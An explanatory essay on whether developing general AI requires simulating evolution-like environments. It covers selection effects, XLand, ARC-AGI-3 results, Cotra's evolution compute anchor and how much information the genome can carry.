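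This is an intuition about an experiment nobody can run, and Ngo admits the filter affects it too. Chimpanzees would probably do well for the same reasons humans did. If general intelligence depends on something ancient, such as sexual selection, then most animals share our good luck, but a simulated world might not. A reader suggested elephants as a case in Ngo's favour, since they have huge brains, long social lives and trunks that can manipulate objects, but never developed human-level intelligence. Ngo replied that this was very little information, because if elephants had reached human-level intelligence first, they would be asking the same question about primates.

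Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected that evolution had to solve problems that an AI doesn't. Speaking and understanding speech are each of little use without the other, and the abilities needed to run a technological society bring little advantage before one exists. Byrnes suspected that these chicken-and-egg problems explain why evolution took so long. An AI can start with existing human language, and he thought GPT-3 had shown that this was enough for it to develop a wide range of human-like concepts. He thought GPT-3 was held back by its architecture rather than its environment.

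Ngo accepted the point about language and edited his post. He also agreed that GPT-3 was a reason to think environments mattered less than he had supposed. But he doubted whether predicting text would teach a model to reason. He compared GPT-3 with the chess computer Deep Blue, which had also succeeded at a task that turned out not to require general intelligence, though he considered GPT-3 a weaker example.

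Later events have partly settled this. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that, as of March 2026, the latest models without extended reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1, a set of small grid puzzles from 2019. Reasoning models do very well on the same puzzles, and they are still transformers, like GPT-3. They differ mainly in their training and in how much they think before they answer. So Byrnes was probably wrong that reasoning needed a new architecture, and Ngo's suspicion that text prediction alone would fall short looks right. But those reasoning models began as text predictors, so Byrnes was right about how much of evolution's work human language could replace.

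### Evidence that survives the selection effect

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) look for facts about evolution that are informative even after allowing for the filter. They compare a universe where most planets with life produce human-level intelligence with one where only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. In both, every civilisation finds that its own planet produced such intelligence.

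Philosophers disagree about how to reason in this situation. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. The easy universe contains vastly more observers like us, so the assumption makes it about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as the alternative, and hardly any biological evidence could outweigh that. Shulman and Bostrom note that many people will object to drawing such a strong empirical conclusion from almost no observation. The assumption also makes it certain that there are infinitely many observers like us, if this had any prior probability above zero.

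The self-sampling assumption, a more cautious approach, is that you should reason as if you were a random member of all observers. Every observer comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, so its evolution here is uninformative. But this applies only to developments that were necessary for us to exist, and we would be here whether or not bats had evolved echolocation. If one hypothesis has echolocation on every planet with observers and another has it on 1 per cent of them, finding it on Earth multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis relative to the second by 100.

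Intelligence also evolved outside the human line. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had an extremely primitive nervous system, so octopuses developed their large nervous systems, memory and tool use independently. Crows and ravens separated from our line about 300 million years ago, and a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants separated about 100 million years ago and may be comparable in intelligence to nonhuman apes. Flexible learning therefore evolved in animals with quite different lives and surroundings, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only one very special environment could produce it.

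Shulman and Bostrom are careful about how far this goes. The wormlike ancestor may already have had some lucky feature that made later intelligence easy. Eyes have evolved in many lineages, for instance, but all of them use proteins and some genes that a common ancestor already had. A crow's brain might also work in a way that doesn't extend to human-level thought, just as a chess program doesn't extend to anything beyond chess. And no other species has reached our level independently. (This last fact is weaker than it looks, because the first species to get there may prevent others from following.)

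They also use the timing of evolution, following Brandon Carter and Robin Hanson. Hanson imagines someone who has an hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and we hear about the attempt only if all five open. In the successful attempts, a lock that would normally take a hundred hours opens about as quickly as one that would normally take one hour, because both had to open within the hour. The time left over is also about as long as the typical gap between one hard lock and the next. Earth has somewhat more than a billion habitable years left out of about five and a half billion, so evolution probably passed through only a handful of hard steps, meaning steps that would normally take longer than the planet's habitable life. With seven hard steps, only 21 per cent of planets that produced intelligence would have done so as early as Earth. The same model allows at most one hard step in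 the 6 million years since our line split from the chimpanzees'.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the argument from evolution but doesn't refute it. On the self-sampling assumption, the evolutionary record moderately supports the view that human-level intelligence wasn't extremely hard to evolve once nervous systems existed.

The timing limits how many hard steps there were, but not how hard each one was, just as it can't distinguish the million-year lock from the hundred-hour lock. A single step between apes and humans could have been extraordinarily unlikely, and one such step would be enough for Ngo's hard paths hypothesis. But if that step was the invention of language and culture, as Byrnes's argument would suggest, a model trained on human writing can skip it.

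Shulman and Bostrom also think it more plausible that intelligence would evolve more efficiently in an artificial world, designed to test abstract reasoning with steadily harder problems, than in an imitation of nature. If so, well-designed tasks matter more than realistic physics.

### Worlds built for variety

DeepMind tried to build something of this kind. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) trained agents in XLand, a program that generates three-dimensional worlds and games to play in them. A task combines a landscape, a goal for each player and the behaviour of up to two other players. Goals combine simple relations such as "near", "on", "see" and "hold". For example, a player might meet its goal either by holding a purple sphere while near a yellow one or by seeing an opponent who isn't holding the yellow one. An episode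 lasts 900 steps, or two minutes in real time, and the player earns a point for every step at which its goal is met.

The agent trained on 700,000 games, which did not include Capture the Flag, Hide and Seek or Tag, yet it played all three reasonably well. It scored above zero on every evaluation task that a person could solve. This is a low bar, because satisfying the goal for a moment is enough, but an agent trained only on Go would have scored nothing. The agent also learned some useful general habits. When it didn't know how to reach a goal, it tried things until it recognised that the goal was satisfied.

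Variety alone didn't produce this, since Stooke and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning on a fixed mixture of tasks failed. They had to keep changing the mixture to suit the agents' current abilities, and let each generation of agents learn from the one before. This resembles Ngo's distinction on a small scale, because training in the same worlds could produce a fairly general agent but in many cases would achieve little. It also shows that designers can sometimes guide agents towards general competence by choosing the order of the tasks.

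With some additional training, the agent could learn a new task, often one on which an agent trained from scratch failed completely. Stooke and colleagues say this takes little compute, because 100 million further steps took about half an hour on their computers. But at XLand's speed, 100 million steps are about five months of continuous play.

DeepMind's later agent AdA (Adaptive Agent) needed much less. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) tested it on 30 hand-written tasks kept out of training. AdA got several trials at each task and could use what happened in earlier ones. Human players attempted the same tasks. Both improved with more trials, and on most tasks AdA's scores rose at least as steeply as the humans', especially over the first few trials. Across a larger test set, AdA improved with practice on more than 80 per cent of tasks.

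So training across enough tasks can teach an agent to learn quickly, even when the training itself was slow. But both agents learned in a very small world. XLand's movable objects come in three colours and four shapes, the controls never change, and objects always obey the same physics. A new XLand game is roughly as new to the agent as a new card game is to someone who already knows the deck. Neither experiment shows that its agent could cope with different objects, let alone with contracts and customers.

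### Environments for language models

Pretraining lets developers use ordinary computer work as the training environment, because a model that has read about contracts and customers doesn't have to discover them from reward. A typical programming environment contains a software project with a bug, a description of the bug, an isolated computer on which the model can read files and run commands, and tests that pass only if the model has fixed the bug. Developers build some environments themselves and buy others from specialised companies.

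*ARC-AGI-3* gives two conditions under which today's reasoning models can automate a field: the pretrained model must know enough about it, and there must be an exact way to check whether an answer is correct. Assembling the knowledge and building the checkers is harder than supplying the computer, and it is expensive even for programming, where a computer can run the tests. The ARC Prize Foundation therefore expects automation to spread first to the fields where that expense pays off.

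The foundation's own experience shows how much work a good environment can take. It wanted small games for testing models rather than training them, but the difficulties are similar. It set up a game studio, found the commercial engine Unity too slow, and wrote its own. Thinking of new games was often harder than programming them. To limit wins by luck, the studio ran automatic players that pressed buttons at random for up to a million steps, and it rejected levels that a random player would solve more than once in 10,000 attempts. It also compared games for similarity. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

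Next, 486 human testers tried 414 candidate games in sessions that paid $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game solved. Even if each tester came only once, the fees totaled at least $56,000, not counting the developers' wages. The final collection has only 135 games, compared with XLand's 700,000.

Language models can write tasks much more cheaply. A developer can have a model generate new tasks and attempt them, check the solutions with a reliable program, and then train the model on the reasoning that led to correct solutions. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how repeating this could produce millions of tasks. But the method only works when a program can reliably check the solutions, so it can produce many grid puzzles but very few negotiation tasks.

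It can also make a model look more general than it is. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that leading models have in effect practised for its two earlier tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not anyone intended it. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it sent the model grids of plain numbers without naming the test. The model's reasoning still correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC puzzles use for those numbers. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has suggested that developers throughout the industry may unwittingly model their training environments on published tests, because they want good results on them and look there for ideas about what to train.

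If he is right, test scores will rise faster than general ability, and comparisons between similar tests should reveal the difference. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports one such case. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version of the model, scored over 90 per cent on both of the older ARC tests, where the model has to infer a rule from a few examples, but only 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, where it has to find the rules by playing.

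The ARC Prize Foundation concludes more broadly that these models' reasoning remains tied to the fields they have practised. If so, the simulation premise would be true because developers would need a new set of environments for every kind of work, not because any single environment would have to be impossibly complex. For many kinds of work, nobody knows how to write the checker.

### ARC-AGI-3 as a test of unfamiliar games

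The 135 games test this claim. A player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured squares and can at most press a few keys, undo a move and click on a square. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The games rely on basic ideas about objects, shapes, simple physics and other agents, and avoid words, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go". Most of the games are private, and these deliberately use different mechanics from the 25 public ones.

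Humans solve 100 per cent of the games, but only collectively. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation required at least two of them to finish every level the first time they encountered it. Six or more players succeeded at many of the games. A successful attempt typically took about eight minutes.

An AI system's score depends on whether it finishes and how many actions it takes. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking doesn't lower the score. For each level, the foundation divides the number of actions a fairly good human needed by the number the AI needed, and squares the result. A system that takes ten times as many actions as the human would get 1 per cent for that level. Later levels count for more, and the test stops a model once it has used five times the typical human number of actions.

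At the release in March 2026, no leading model reached 1 per cent. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a best score of 0.37 per cent, from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The foundation's revised paper in April, which uses a somewhat less demanding human baseline, put Claude Opus 4.6 first with 0.50 per cent. Inefficient play can't explain scores this low, because a model that finished every level just before the cut-off would still get about 4 per cent. These models were failing almost everywhere.

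An experiment with Opus 4.6 suggests why. Researchers at Duke University wrote a harness for a few of the public games. It let the model use code to look through its past moves. The harness raised the model's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent in a version of one game, but in another game the model scored 0 with or without it. The model could evidently perceive the grids and choose sensible moves when people had supplied a suitable strategy, but it couldn't reliably come up with the strategy itself.

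Scores then rose quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol held the record at 7.8 per cent until Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* later reported that Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard harness and 99.9 per cent on one that uses the provider's own context management.

The two harnesses differ in what the model retains between moves. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that the standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. The other, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long histories to fit the context window.

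The 62.7 per cent is the figure to compare with the earlier models' scores, and it is up from 0.50 per cent at the release. A model could get the same score by finishing every level with about 26 per cent more actions than the human baseline, or by playing perfectly on some games and failing on others, so the score doesn't mean that Astra solved 62.7 per cent of the games.

The 99.9 per cent score shows that almost none of Astra's remaining failures came from an inability to work out unfamiliar rules. When Astra could keep its train of thought, it solved almost everything about as efficiently as the human baseline or better. ARC Prize reports that it used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels and wrote down a game's rules in a compact notation of its own. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that Astra still scored 96.7 per cent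 on the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to none.

François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, considers general settings that every customer can use fair, and distinguishes them from harnesses that contain knowledge about the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Such settings helped GPT-5.6 Sol score 38.3 per cent in a test that OpenAI ran itself, so the higher score should not be dismissed as the product of a trick like Duke's. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) suggests by its title a starting score of around 13 per cent rather than 7.8, so the two published scores may not come from the same games or conditions. Either way, poor memory caused some of the apparent failure to generalise in early 2026.

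A more serious doubt is that the latest models may have practiced on similar games. The format had been public for months by the time they were trained by developers who could have generated any number of such games. The Decoder raises this possibility for Opus 5 and cites Witness, a private collection of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5's gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was far smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on games of this kind. ARC Prize instead attributes the ARC-AGI-3 improvement to better logical reasoning, and Anthropic hasn't explained it.

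Both explanations could be partly right. Practice on thousands of similar games might teach a model some real skill at exploring and testing guesses, as well as familiarity with common mechanics. But the private games were new to the models, and none of the leading models could play them in March. The easy paths hypothesis looks considerably stronger than it did in 2020 for networks that start from human text, because developers took them from near-total failure to human efficiency at unfamiliar games without simulating anything like our ancestors' world.

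But the ARC games also leave out most of what makes real environments hard to train in. Nothing changes until the player moves, a game ends within minutes, and the program can determine with certainty whether the player has won. The foundation's engine can run the games at more than 1,000 frames a second. An agent learning to retain customers has none of these advantages, and may have to wait until next year to find out whether a customer renews a contract.

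## What it would cost to repeat evolution in a computer

If evolution supplied the priors that let animals learn quickly, developers could in principle get similar ones by simulating the evolution of animals. Hardly anyone expects them to do this, but people have used the computation it would take as an upper limit on what is needed to develop general intelligence. Natural selection produced general intelligence by blind trial and error, so engineers who search at least as cleverly should need no more computation than a simulation of that process would.

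### The evolution anchor

The best-known estimate comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* ("TAI" is transformative AI). Cotra wanted to predict when developers could afford to train a transformative model, so she needed to know how much computation this would take with 2020's methods. Since the human brain was the only working example of general intelligence, she based six guesses on biology and called them anchors.

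Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* (2022) summarises Cotra's six anchors. The lowest, about 10²⁸ FLOP, starts from the computation in one person's brain between birth and the age of 32. Four others, based on the size of the brain or the genome, range from about 10³² to 10³⁷. The evolution anchor, at about 10⁴¹, is the computation in all animals' nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra gave it a 10 per cent weight, and kept another 10 per cent for the possibility that all six anchors were much too low.

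She calculated it by multiplying three numbers:

length of evolution × animals alive at any time × computation per animal
= 10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP per second
= 10⁴¹ FLOP

The length of evolution is the safest of these estimates. Cotra dates the first nervous systems to about 600 million years ago, or 1.9 × 10¹⁶ seconds, though she also mentions a billion years, or 3.2 × 10¹⁶ seconds. Using either figure unrounded would only double or triple the total.

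The number of animals is an estimate for nematodes, tiny worms that number between 10²⁰ and 10²² today. Cotra uses worms because there are so many of them. At 10⁴ FLOP per second each, they together perform 10²⁵ FLOP per second. Seven billion people at 10¹⁵ each perform 7 × 10²⁴, and there were no people for most of evolutionary history. Her sum leaves out all the animals in between, such as insects and fish.

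The computation per animal is the least certain input. The best-studied nematode has 302 neurons and about 5,000 synapses (connections between neurons), so 10⁴ FLOP per second is about two operations per synapse per second. This is consistent with Cotra's figure for people, which works out to one to ten operations per synapse per second. But Open Philanthropy, the funder where Cotra worked, published a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second for the human brain. If the figure for worms is equally uncertain, the total could be from 10³⁹ to 10⁴³ FLOP.

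As of September 2025, the largest training run for which Epoch AI had published an estimate was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The evolution anchor is 200 trillion times larger. Developers have probably trained larger models since, but even a run a hundred times the size of Grok 4's would fall short of the anchor by a factor of two trillion.

In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a draft from a 2023 mentorship programme, Ahuja and Schmidt put GPT-4's training at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as much computation as the world's nematodes would perform in about two seconds. Anyone who treated the evolution anchor as a literal requirement would therefore expect very little from GPT-4.

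### The missing world

Sempere objected in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022) that Cotra had counted the computation done by brains but not the computation needed to simulate their environment. A neuron's activity depends on what the animal senses, which depends on its surroundings and on what it has just done. Similarly, a program that learns Go has to keep track of the board as well as run its network. Updating a Go board takes almost no compute, but updating a planet might take more than simulating all the brains on it, in which case 10⁴¹ FLOP would not be an upper bound.

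This mattered to Sempere because he believed that actually repeating evolution would probably produce something as intelligent as a person. He had therefore found the anchor unusually persuasive.

He gives two examples of the computing power a simulated world might need. At the low end, the recommended hardware for the video game Minecraft performs about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second. At the high end, for a planet like Earth with a complex atmosphere, he mentions a £1.2 billion supercomputer that is capable of 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second and is intended only for simulating the atmosphere. He doesn't estimate a total, and says the error could be many factors of ten.

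Ahuja and Schmidt calculated the total computation for such examples. Running the Minecraft hardware for 10¹⁶ seconds takes 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. For the atmosphere, they chose an older and slower computer than Sempere's and got 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Using Sempere's supercomputer would raise this to 6 × 10³² FLOP, still less than a hundred-millionth of Cotra's total.

His own examples fall far short of overturning the anchor. But they don't show that simulating the world would take little compute, because one copy of Minecraft is a small world for a few players, and a weather model contains no food, soil or predators. A blogger called Meandering Moose instead estimated the compute needed to simulate every atom. He took 10¹⁰ people with 10²⁸ atoms each, multiplied by a million to cover other life and the environment, and allowed one FLOP per atom per second. His total was 10⁶⁰ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt think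 that one operation per atom is far too few and the factor of a million is arbitrary, but also that many of the atoms were probably irrelevant to human intelligence.

They originally set out to narrow this enormous range but gave up after about 20 hours. They couldn't decide how much detail the world needed, how large it had to be, or which quiet periods of evolution they could skip. Simulating only what human senses can detect, for instance, would leave out the microorganisms that affected human evolution. Every such choice also replaces what evolution did with a guess about what would have been enough, and the anchor had appealed to people because it seemed to avoid such guesses.

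### Four replies

A simulation doesn't have to compute anything that no animal will ever perceive. Alexey Guzey, who reviewed Sempere's post, agreed that this probably cuts the computation by orders of magnitude, but pointed out that working out what an animal perceives requires some computation on its surroundings. If a fox eats most of the rabbits in a valley, the next hungry animal to arrive must find few rabbits there, so the simulation has to keep some account of the valley even while no animal is perceiving it.

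One commenter tried to show that the saving is large enough by allotting 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP per second to simulating the world. This adds 40 per cent to the computation needed for the brains, too little to matter in such a rough estimate. Spread over the Earth's surface, it gives every ten-metre square about 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second, rather more than Minecraft's recommended hardware provides. Critics doubted that the world could be divided so neatly, since animals and objects move between squares.

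With 10²¹ nematodes on Earth, each square would also contain about 200 million of them, leaving 4,000 FLOP per second for each worm. Giving every worm 10¹¹ FLOP per second instead would raise the total for all of evolution to 10⁴⁸ FLOP. The commenter thought that the worms didn't matter much and that the computation should go to larger animals. But nearly all of the 10⁴¹ FLOP is computation in worms, so if they can be ignored, the anchor would have to be recalculated without their nervous systems. The commenter later conceded that the estimate might not satisfy people who put a lot of weight on the anchor.

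In her own report, Cotra gives a different reason to expect that simulating the world would take little computation. She understood that game-playing agents used about as much computation as the games themselves, and she expected larger agents to keep improving in the same games. If the same held for evolution, simulating the world would roughly double the computation needed. Misha Yagudin, the other reviewer of Sempere's post, thought that leaving out an extra 10 per cent would be within the anchor's precision, but that leaving out a factor of ten would be a mistake and a factor of 10¹⁰ a disaster. Cotra was not very confident that the world would need so little computation, and her evidence comes from games that people designed to run on ordinary computers.

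Another reply is that designers can give clearer feedback than nature does. A clever animal may drown in a flood while a stupid one has ten offspring, so natural selection needs many generations to detect a small advantage. Cotra suggests that an artificial environment could test directly for the behaviour its designers want. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, gives the anchor a weight of only 3 per cent because he thinks evolutionary methods are much less efficient than modern training. Critics generally accepted that people could do better than nature, but disagreed about how much. The saving in computation also depends on designers knowing what to test for, which they may not if Ngo's hard paths hypothesis is right.

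Evolution may also have involved far more animals than necessary. Cotra notes that population size depends on how many animals a habitat can support, not on how many evolution needs. The roboticist Alan Winfield's population guesses give an idea of how much this could matter. His *Estimating the Energy Cost of (Artificial) Evolution* (2014) assumes that our hominid ancestors numbered about 1,000 at any time over 6 million years. If they had all had modern human brains, they would have performed about 2 × 10³² FLOP in total, half a billion times less than Cotra's figure.

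That calculation leaves out earlier ancestors and every animal that the hominids ate, fled from or competed with. Winfield himself doubts that anyone can separate the hominids from these other species, because species shape one another's surroundings, and he thinks we cannot know how much of Earth's life was necessary for humans to evolve. Ahuja and Schmidt add that a smaller population produces fewer mutations for selection to work on. Evolution seems very likely to have involved more animals than necessary, but nobody knows whether by a factor of ten or a billion.

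The last reply is that none of this changes the forecasts much, because developers will find a way to build transformative AI with less compute long before they can use 10⁴¹ FLOP. Sempere mostly accepted this. He suggested that readers change their expectations by between 0.1 and 10 per cent, depending on how much they had relied on the anchor.

Later experience supports the reply. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) finds that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so removing them barely changes Cotra's forecast. (It gives the evolution anchor as 10⁴⁵ FLOP, which is not what her inputs produce.) Her median date of about 2050 now looks too late mainly because she expected better algorithms to make training about 30 per cent more efficient each year, and the actual improvement was about 200 per cent. But the reply concedes Sempere's objection, which was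 about where the ceiling is rather than how much it affects the forecast.

### The energy cost

Winfield approached the question through energy, because simulating creatures uses electricity. His upper bound on the energy used by natural evolution is all the solar energy that living things have captured since photosynthesis began, about 5.7 × 10¹² exajoules (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules). For comparison, humanity used about 539 exajoules in 2010.

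His lower bound counts only the food that our direct ancestors needed, from single-celled organisms onwards. He gives this as about 8,000 exajoules, but his inputs multiply to about 800, so he apparently converted units incorrectly. The corrected figure equals about 18 months of human energy use. The two bounds differ by a factor of about seven billion, mostly because nobody knows which other species to include.

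Winfield's estimate for artificial evolution starts with a small robot controller of about 100 artificial neurons. Evolving one might take 1,000 generations of 100 simulated robots, which a workstation could finish in ten hours using 9,000 kilojoules, or 90 joules per robot. Evolution in richer simulated worlds takes much more computation. He cites a 2014 experiment by Auerbach and Bongard that used 100 processor-years to evolve virtual creatures whose only skill was crossing ridged ice.

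Winfield estimates that a creature with as many synapses as a person might take 10¹⁰ to 10¹² times more resources to simulate than one with a worm's nervous system. In a later essay, *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence*, he estimates that simulating and testing one such creature would take 0.1 exajoules. He then multiplies by a million to cover populations, generations, other species and failed attempts, which gives 100,000 exajoules, or nearly 200 years of humanity's energy use.

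This estimate is closer to a guess than a bound. Multiplying 90 joules by 10¹² gives about 0.0001 exajoules per creature, but Winfield's figure is a thousand times higher. He argues that complex creatures need longer tests, but doesn't calculate how much longer. On the other hand, a factor of a million is very small, since it would cover only a thousand creatures of a single species for a thousand generations, with no second attempt.

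Cotra's total would need far more energy than this. At 10¹² FLOP per joule, roughly the efficiency of current AI chips, 10⁴¹ FLOP would take 10¹¹ exajoules, or almost 200 million years of human energy use at the 2010 rate. Astral Codex Ten reports that the computation used in the largest training runs has been growing 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, it would close the gap between Grok 4 and the evolution anchor in about 26 years, but the growth can't continue for that long unless computers become enormously more energy-efficient.

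The available energy also limits how much computation nature could have done. The forecaster Ege Erdil treated the Earth as a computer that runs on the 4 × 10²⁴ joules it receives from the sun each year. Erdil started from the minimum energy physically needed to erase one bit of information, allowed for the inefficiency of real systems and for energy that evolution never used, and estimated 10⁴⁵ FLOP over a billion years.

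Ahuja and Schmidt tried to tighten this estimate by assuming that nature converts energy into computation no more efficiently than a human brain or body does. They report upper bounds of 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP using the brain and 2 × 10⁴⁰ using the body, both slightly below Cotra's figure. But the method they describe doesn't lead to these numbers. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 20 watts performs 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule. At that efficiency, a billion years of sunlight would yield about 2 × 10⁴⁷ FLOP. Even with 10¹² FLOP per second, the lowest figure they give for the brain, the result is 2 × 10⁴⁴. Their reassessment is therefore weak evidence that 10⁴¹ FLOP is a high enough upper bound.

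Simulating a process can take much more energy than the process itself, so even a correct bound of this kind wouldn't answer Sempere. Winfield estimates that when the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, its computers used about 50,000 times as much energy as he did. A computer might need more energy to simulate the Earth than the Earth has ever received. Ahuja and Schmidt accept this limitation.

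### What the figure can bound

Cotra's estimate is best understood as a rough ceiling on the compute needed for the nervous systems, not on the total, because nobody has found a defensible figure for simulating their environment. About 10⁴¹ FLOP should be enough for the nervous systems, give or take a few orders of magnitude, if the search is as efficient as natural selection and the environment takes little compute to run. Even this assumes that Earth's history was typical. Erdil estimates that the selection effect on our existence could raise the figure by up to six more orders of magnitude.

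It doesn't set a minimum either. Some replies to Sempere fail as defences of the ceiling but are still good reasons to think a deliberate search could need much less compute. Repeating evolution in full isn't feasible, but getting useful priors need not take as much compute. Developers can take some of them from human writing, as they did with GPT-4, or have a computer search directly for better learning rules.

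The amount of computation a search takes is also a poor guide to the size of what it finds. Finding a short password by trial and error can take billions of attempts, but the password itself fits on a scrap of paper. Likewise, whatever a newborn animal inherits from evolution that makes it a fast learner has to fit in a fertilised egg.

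## What evolution passes on to a newborn animal

A fertilised egg contains DNA and the machinery to use it, but no record of anything the parents learned. Yet the animal that grows from it may walk, hunt or recognise a face almost as soon as it is born. Whether evolution explains why animals learn so quickly depends on what they can inherit through the egg and how much information the egg can hold.

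### Five forms of evolved prior

Most obviously, evolution passes on ready-made behaviour. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador gives the example of spiders, which can hunt from birth. Deer mice are another example. Closely related species dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity, and mice raised by a foster mother of another species still dig like their biological parents, so they can't have learned the design from her.

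Animals also inherit brain wiring. In an inbred strain of the nematode *C. elegans*, each worm's 302 neurons connect in largely the same pattern. Larger brains are less uniform, but primates, including people, have a particular area of the cortex that responds to faces. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces to other things when they first see them, and people may respond to face-like shapes even in the womb, according to *Complex computation from developmental priors*. The wiring makes faces easy to notice, but the animal still has to learn to recognize individuals.

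A learning rule determines what an animal learns from an experience. A rat that falls ill after a meal will avoid that taste in future, often after a single illness, but it doesn't readily connect the illness with a light or sound that accompanied the meal. It inherits a strong tendency to associate illness with food, not a list of poisons. Rats also inherit a way of making maps of their surroundings. When pups first explore outside the nest, certain cells in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, start responding to particular places. The animal makes a new map in each new environment.

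Built-in rewards and punishments make some things attractive or unpleasant without any training. The smell of fox urine repels rats, and blood attracts sharks. Unlike a ready-made behaviour, a reward doesn't fix how the animal obtains it, so the animal can learn whatever works where it lives.

Finally, animals inherit a timetable of development. A gosling becomes attached to a large moving thing it sees in its first day or so, usually its mother, and doesn't easily form such attachments later. A colt walks within hours of birth, while a squirrel needs months before it can jump from tree to tree. A timetable can work like a curriculum in machine learning by determining which experiences come first and when each has the most effect.

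Zador believes that most animal behaviour is inherited rather than the product of clever learning, mainly because animals have too little time to learn it. One system that answers questions about images was trained on more than 10 million labelled examples. A child would have to ask a question every second, day and night, for about four months to get that many. Children don't learn to see that way, but they might have a powerful method of learning from unlabelled experience, which is far more plentiful. Even this wouldn't help a colt much in its first few hours.

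He also explains why evolution should favour inherited abilities where possible. Suppose one species performs at 98 per cent of its adult level at birth, while another starts at 50 per cent and needs a month to catch up. If the adults are equally capable, the first species will outcompete the second, because more of its young survive and they can breed sooner. Learning is useful when the world varies too much for inherited behaviour to be enough. An animal that eats fruit can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local fruit trees are.

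This explains walking, hunting and burrowing well, since they are much the same in every generation. It explains less about a teenager learning to drive, because driving is too recent for evolution to have prepared us for it. If evolution helps there, it must be through something more general, such as vision, a good learning rule or a fear of collisions.

### How much fits in a genome

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each has four possible values and so takes 2 bits to store, which means the genome can hold at most 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. *The data black hole at the center of AI* gives 3 gigabytes, but that is the size of a file that uses one byte per base pair.

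Zador compares this with what it would take to list the brain's connections. He assumes 10¹¹ neurons with about 1,000 synapses each, or 10¹⁴ synapses in total. To record where one synapse leads, the list must identify one neuron out of 10¹¹:

log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 37 bits per synapse
37 bits × 10¹⁴ synapses = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

This is about 460 terabytes, roughly 600,000 times the capacity of the genome. Recording each connection's strength would take a few more bits per synapse. Even if the genome did nothing except wire the brain, it would have one bit for every 17,000 synapses.

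The genome also helps build the rest of the body, so 0.75 gigabytes is an upper limit on the information it carries about the brain. Only 1 to 2 per cent of the genome codes for proteins, but we can't reduce the limit to that fraction, because some of the remaining DNA controls when and where cells use their genes, and this affects how the brain grows. Nobody knows how far below 0.75 gigabytes the brain's share lies.

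The genome of the worm C. elegans could easily hold a complete list of its neural connections. It has about 10⁸ base pairs, or 2 × 10⁸ bits, while a table of every possible connection among the worm's 302 neurons has only about 91,000 entries. The human genome is about 30 times larger than the worm's, but the human brain has some 300 million times as many neurons. Even the genome of the marbled lungfish, which Zador notes is more than 40 times the size of ours, would be about 15,000 times too small to list the human brain's connections.

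A small genome can still specify a large brain, because the same rule can apply billions of times. A rule that connects each cell to its four nearest neighbours is enough to wire a grid of any size. A slightly richer rule might connect only cells of opposite colours. In a real brain, molecules on the cells' surfaces can serve as the colours, and growing nerve fibres use them to find their destinations. Neuroscientists have also long suspected that the neocortex, the folded outer part of a mammal's brain, consists of many copies of one basic circuit. If so, the genome would need to describe that circuit only once.

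Zador gives a stranger example of a short rule: given the rules of Go, find the network that plays it as well as possible. The rule fits in one sentence, but following it takes an enormous amount of computation. The size of the genome therefore limits how much information an animal inherits, but not how much computation its development and learning then do.

Rules can't produce every possible brain, though. With 6 billion bits there are at most 2⁶ ⁰⁰⁰ ⁰⁰⁰ ⁰⁰⁰ different genomes, and there are so many more possible wiring diagrams that almost none of them can be described in so few bits. Evolution can only reach those regular enough to have such a short description.

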